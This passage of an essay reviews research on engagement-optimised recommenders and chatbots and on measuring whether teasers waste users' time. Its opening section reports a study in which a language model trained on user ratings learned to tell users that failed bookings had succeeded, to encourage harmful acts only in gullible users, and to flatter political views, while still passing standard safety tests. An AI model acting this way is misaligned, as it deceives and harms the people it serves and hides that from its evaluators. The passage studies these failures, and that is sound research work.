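An experiment that predates both episodes shows the learning step under controlled conditions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, the researchers trained it towards the conversations that earned approval, and the updated model went into the next round.

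The model had safety training and behaved well at the start in nearly all the situations they tried. Within a few rounds it had learned to do the following:

- When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had gone through, since they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users in a therapy-style chat wanted to take drugs or commit violence, it encouraged them.
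- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users raised political topics, it agreed strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold.

The researchers kept the users and situations the same when they compared the model before and after training, so the change must have come from optimising the ratings, without anyone telling the model to lie about bookings.

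In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users sensible and only a few gullible, and put hints about each user's character in the background information. Even when just 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else proper advice. This gets more approval than misleading everybody, which would lose the approval of the other 98%. A chatbot could in principle learn to tease in the same way, using cliffhangers only on people who always say yes. Those people might not complain, and an average over all users would barely change.

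The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour slightly but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

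All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers call one setting unrealistic because users who take the harmful step in it always have a good experience. They argue that real feedback need only resemble their simulation for a small minority of users. That seems fair given the result for the 2%, but the study doesn't show how often a commercial model with much stronger safeguards would learn the same thing from real ratings.

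The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, and the model earned no reward for prolonging them, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about teasers. Researchers could easily adapt it by training two copies of the model to answer practical questions, rewarding one for thumbs-up and the other for every further message from the user, and counting how often each left out something it could have included. If only the second copy did so, ratings alone would be an unlikely source of the behaviour. The simulated users would have to respond to hooks roughly as people do, and De Freitas and colleagues' results could help to calibrate them.

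### Counting teasers

Comparing models, or checking that an update has worked, requires defining teasers precisely enough to count them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, includes a criterion for engagement hooks. A language model reads a conversation and judges whether the assistant used any tactic that prolonged it or encouraged a return visit beyond what the user had asked for. The criterion lists cliffhangers first, including "deliberately withholding information that could be given at once". Other tactics include leaving threads unresolved, making users feel guilty about their absence, and offering invitations such as "come back anytime".

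This criterion covers both the companion apps and ChatGPT's teasers, but a single score would mix the two. An assistant fails if it withholds the answer, but also if it answers fully and then says it is always there for the user. Facebook detected withholding more accurately once it treated exaggeration separately, and separating the two behaviours may help here too.

A judge who sees only the finished conversation will also struggle to assess offers that users declined, because the transcript doesn't contain what the model would have said. A tester would learn more by accepting every offer and comparing the result with the original question. If the promised trick is new, relevant and one sentence long, the first answer should have included it. If it repeats the first answer, or changes whenever the tester asks again, the model probably offered something it didn't have.

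## Ranking by what users say in surveys

Asking viewers is the obvious way to find out whether a video was worth watching. YouTube does this, and researchers did something similar when they re-ranked Twitter by stated preference. But a platform can ask about only a tiny fraction of what it shows, so it ranks mostly by predicted answers, which are another proxy.

### How Facebook turns a few answers into a score

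Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users to answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for the sampling and for people who ignore the question.

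That is far too few to train a large recommender from scratch. Meta adds a small layer to its main ranking model, which already predicts how each user will behave towards each video. The layer takes those predictions and some features of the user and the video as inputs, and learns which combinations go with a good survey answer. For example, a predicted long watch might be a good sign only when the model also predicts a like. To reduce noise, the engineers convert the five-point answers to yes or no before training. The trained layer can score any video for any user, including people who have never seen the survey.

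The score is one term in the final ranking formula, where a high score gives a video a modest boost and a low one demotes it. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, to rebuild its profile of each user's interests so that the search for candidates finds more suitable videos.

Meta compared the layer with the rule of thumb it had previously used to guess people's interests. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of predicted matches that users confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Taken together, these figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos were real matches, which makes it possible to reconstruct roughly what happened to every 1,000 of them:

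| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches it found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches it missed | 215 | 133 |
| False matches | 191 | 151 |
| Mismatches it recognised | 416 | 456 |

Always answering "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. So the old rule was very poor, and the new model is a moderate improvement. Social Media Today reported that alignment with users' interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, which exaggerates the gain because it compares the old rule's precision with the new model's accuracy.

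In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention, without saying by how much. The improvement in ratings is less impressive because Meta had trained the model to predict answers to the same question, but it still shows that the predictions worked with live users. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, the models and their inputs change frequently, so the January description may already be out of date.

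### What the question rewards

Meta describes the model's output as the probability that a user is satisfied with a video, but the survey question is about interests. A video can match someone's interests perfectly and still waste their time. A keen locksmith, for example, would presumably say that the clip of the locked safe matched his interests "a great deal", even if the safe was never opened.

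The survey question may even favour teasers. Curiosity requires partial knowledge, and people usually know most about the subjects that interest them. If a locksmith sees a teaser about a locked safe and the survey appears while he is still wondering what is inside, his curiosity may well lead him to give a higher rating.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared this question with two others. They collected between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each question across 18 countries, then added each set of answers to a model that predicted which users would return the next day.

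| Added to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| How likely the user thinks they are to come back for similar posts | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a statistically significant difference. A cliffhanger should do best on that question, since anyone who has just watched part one can truthfully say they are very likely to come back for more. "Was this video worth your time?" is much closer to measuring satisfaction, but it made no significant difference. A company that chose its survey question by how well it predicted retention would therefore discard the one most likely to expose the loop.

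Bakhshi and colleagues then ranked videos by predicted answers to the return question. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%, which suggests the new ranking at least wasn't annoying people. They acknowledge that the test was short and that each answer concerns a single video, not the session around it.

Videos that match users' declared interests can also get less watch time. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that on Instagram, videos recommended because of a user's declared interests got likes 11.55% of the time, against 9.90% for other recommendations, but users skipped more of them within three seconds and spent less time on them. A platform would therefore have reached opposite conclusions by measuring likes and by measuring time spent. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the two sets of videos may have differed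 in other ways.

### What platform staff know about other signals

Most of the relevant experiments are private. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) wrote up a one-day workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. They start from the finding that ranking by predicted engagement clearly keeps more people coming back than showing posts in chronological order, then ask whether anything else improves retention further.

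Participants thought that many measures of quality did. These are scores for the item itself, whoever is watching, such as whether a post is informative or looks like clickbait. The public evidence comes mainly from two experiments, and in both the early results pointed the wrong way:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms from some users' ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
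| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |

The Facebook result matters most here because the terms with the biggest impact were those against clickbait and against sites stuffed with adverts. Users who saw more of both were more active for a while but less active in the end. The experiment removed several terms at once, so the eventual drop can't be attributed to clickbait alone. Cunningham and colleagues say that tests for deciding whether to launch a change typically last one or two weeks. A test that short would probably have favoured the clickbait if activity were the only measure.

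The case for surveys about individual items is weaker. Five of the seven platforms already used them, and several said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention. Others did not report this, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for it. Meta's two reports have since provided some evidence, but one gives no retention figure and the other gives a very small one.

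Predicting the answers is also hard. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. This is regressional Goodhart again, and the effect is large, because videos predicted to score two standard deviations above average will average only 0.4 standard deviations above it on the real survey.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Participants said it was hard to get any answer except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. A company can also choose a question because the answers suit its aims. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. The motive in that case was to reduce misinformation, but a company could use the same method to find a question on which teasers score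 well.

People on Facebook used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but the negative reactions were still useful for ranking. When the company trained a model to predict them and used it in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%.

### Inferring value from one clear signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tried to measure value without surveys. They treated value as a hidden variable that is either present or absent, and estimated its probability from users' behaviour. The method needs an anchor, which is a behaviour whose meaning the designer assumes. For Twitter's notifications, they used clicks on the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody presses it on something they value.

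The anchor reveals what other behaviour means because only unvalued notifications can attract a press. For any behaviour, such as a reply,

P(not valued | reply) = P(press | reply) / P(press | reply and not valued)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people press the button on 2% of the notifications they reply to but don't value, and on 0.2% of all the notifications they reply to. Then they don't value a tenth of the notifications they reply to, so there is a 90% chance that they value any given one.

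The formula goes wrong if a behaviour changes how readily people press the button. On Twitter, clicking did. People often opened a notification to find out what it was before they rejected it, so a model that ignored this treated clicks as a bad sign. Adding the link changed the estimates completely, from a starting assumption of 0.5:

| Behaviour | Probability of value, ignoring the link | Including the link |
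|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Lingering over 6 seconds | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |

This is one of the few methods that account for clicks made only to find something out. But it relies on the anchor, which works badly for the sustained-curiosity loop. Someone who still hopes to learn what is in the safe has no reason to press "See less often", so a teaser that keeps that hope alive will attract few presses, and the model will count the time spent lingering as value. The estimate for replies is also hard to reconcile with the later finding on X that replies barely matched users' own values.

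Milli, Belli and Hardt made another assumption to estimate how often people open things they don't value. They compared notifications sent at random with those chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this approach heuristic, and point out that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people would click the chosen notifications more for reasons other than value.

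### Separating temptation from enrichment

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings and choices together. In their model, each item has some enrichment, meaning what the user gets from it, and some temptation, which makes the user pick it regardless. Both affect choices and ratings, in different proportions. If enrichment counts for a quarter of a choice and three quarters of a rating, roughly the typical values in their simulations, then

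Choice score = 0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation

Rating score = 0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation

A platform that knew both scores could solve for the two unknowns. Enrichment, for example, equals (3 × rating score − choice score) / 2. Three invented videos show what this makes possible:

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
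| Lively explanation | 6 | 7 | 6.75 | 6.25 |
| Teaser | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Ranking by choices favours the teaser and ranking by ratings favours the plain answer, but neither is necessarily best, because the user can also leave. Suppose the alternative is a gambling site with a choice score of 6 and an enrichment of 1. A user offered the plain answer will leave to gamble, while a user offered the lively explanation will stay and get an enrichment of 6. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with the same choice score but an enrichment of 9, the platform should offer the plain answer and let the user go. Anwar and colleagues prove that with full knowledge of users and items, the best policy makes this comparison in each round.

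The method depends on the assumption that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. If its share were the same in both, the two equations would be the same and no amount of data could separate the unknowns. The assumption is reasonable when people rate a film after it ends, but doubtful when a survey pops up straight after a cliffhanger, while the user is still in the mood that made them watch. The tests can't show whether the assumption holds, because the users were simulated. A further test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the clicks were simulated and temptation was assumed to have no effect on the ratings.

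### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

Even a platform that measures value well has to change its ranking to use that measure, and the recommender then learns from how people respond to the change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a case where this may have gone badly wrong. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week, it boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once they had been shown one.

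The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. In the boosted group, 18.5% saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it had little chance to learn otherwise. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the system kept using it after the boost ended. In support, they found that the feed shifted towards categories popular with fans of celebrity videos, such as games and anime, and away from others, such as cars and books. There was no increase for live broadcasts, which the ranking change didn't affect.

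The effect's persistence is striking, but its cause is less certain. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations rose 3.9% and celebrity entertainment's only 0.6%, which is odd if the system had discovered a taste for celebrities. People who stay up later may just watch more of what is popular at night. The effect on celebrity recommendations was largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of such content, but those differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers also can't rule out that the clips made people feel warmer towards the platform as a whole.

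Nobody asked the users whether they were glad to have stayed up. The system may have found them videos they liked better, or kept them from sleep they wanted, or both. A platform that wants to demote teasers should keep a comparison group for months and check what the ranking has learned as well as what users did in the first week.

### Measures that could reveal the loop

No single measure distinguishes the sustained-curiosity loop from a good serial or a useful answer, but several together might. The figures below are invented to show the pattern a platform would look for.

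| | Direct answers | Good serial | Endless teasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of each video | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Rating of the whole session, a day later | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Opened questions that the user saw answered | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Users who searched again for the same thing | 5% | 8% | 35% |

The first comparison is between users' ratings of individual items and their rating of the whole session. A user may find each teaser worthwhile when it ends, because they expect the next one to explain it, and realise only afterwards that none did. A session rating far below the item ratings is therefore a warning sign of this, though habit or lost sleep could also cause the gap.

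Some platforms already ask users about their sessions, but Cunningham and colleagues describe surveys that appear at the start of the next session, so people who never return can't answer them. If 60 users out of 100 are happy and all return, while 20 of the 40 unhappy ones do, 75% of those surveyed will be happy. If the feed gets worse and only 5 of the unhappy users return, the figure rises to 92%. A team rewarded for this score could improve it by driving dissatisfied people away. Sending the question by email or notification after a fixed delay would help, if people who have left still read those messages.

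Session surveys also need many answers. Detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations between two versions of a feed takes about 160,000 answers per group by the usual statistical standards. Ranking changes seldom move general satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect, so a company could easily see no difference and wrongly conclude that users didn't mind.

The second measure is how often users reach the answers to the questions that videos raise. A person or a language model could write down the question raised by a title or opening scene, then check whether the user reached the answer, in that video or a later one. The check has to be based on what the user watched, because someone who left halfway would miss an answer in the final ten seconds. For serials, it also has to allow a few days for the user to reach the answer.

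Once creators earned more for answered questions, they would presumably ask easier ones or make up answers. "You won't believe what he found" could lead to a safe full of old newspapers, which would answer the question but disappoint people. Creators could also delay the answer as long as possible, as publishers could under Facebook's measure of reading time. Recording the delay would discourage this, but it would also count against detective stories, which depend on delay. The measure therefore needs to be used with the session rating, which would show whether people minded the wait.

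People close the app both when they have their answer and when they have given up, and their searches can help distinguish the two. Someone who watches three videos about resetting a boiler and then searches for "reset boiler" again probably hasn't found out how, while someone who finishes a video, closes the app and doesn't search again may well have. It also helps to separate sessions that the user chose to end, such as by leaving when a video finishes, from those ended by a flat battery or a compulsory break.

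This measure is easy to game, even by accident. A platform can reduce repeat searches by hiding the search box or by autoplaying another boiler video before the user can type. Frustrated users may leave to ask a chatbot, and the platform will record that as a success. Rewarding chosen endings would encourage creators to give every clip a tidy final shot, whether or not it explained anything. Some repeat searches are also a good sign, because a video that makes someone fond of chess will lead them to search for more videos about it.

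### Who answers

All the survey measures depend on who replies. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Traverse, Potter and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem at Google, and *USM* (2024) addresses it for surveys meant to catch bad experiences. Suppose 1,000 people start a slow video. The 300 who finish it are pleased, and 10% of them answer a survey. The 700 who give up are annoyed, and 1% of them answer. The platform gets 30 good ratings and 7 bad ones, and concludes that 81% of viewers were pleased when only 30% were.

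The standard remedy is to weight each answer by one over the probability that the user would respond. Each of the 30 then counts as 10 people and each of the 7 as 100, which restores the correct total. This works only if the platform knows what affects the response rate. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted their answers by characteristics such as age, region and how active people were. If annoyance stops people from answering, two users who match on all these characteristics can still differ in how annoyed they are, and the weights won't fully correct for that.

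Optimisation can make this worse. A model trained on the answers will learn the tastes of people who answer surveys, so the feed will gradually suit them better than it suits everyone else. They may then stay and answer more surveys while others leave. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) deals with a related problem in A/B tests, where a new version can change who responds as well as how they feel. The company may then launch a version that scores better because the people it annoyed stopped responding.

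### Giving people the answer

The measures so far can show that people were left wanting an answer and wished they had spent their time differently, but not that the first caused the second. A platform could test for a causal link by giving a random group of users the answer early. After a clip that leaves a question open, their next item would be the video that answers it, or a one-line summary if no such video exists. The control group would get the usual next item.

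If the first group watched less and rated the session higher a day later, unresolved curiosity had kept people watching against their own judgement. If they watched less and rated it lower, they had been enjoying the suspense. If they watched just as much, something other than the open question kept them watching. A third group could get an equally good video on the same subject that left the question open, to check that the extra item itself didn't cause the difference.

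The test would work best with a measure of satisfaction that the company did not use to rank videos or decide which versions to launch. Engineers would still see the results and might tune the feed to improve them, so the company would have to change the questions from time to time or let an outside body hold the answers.
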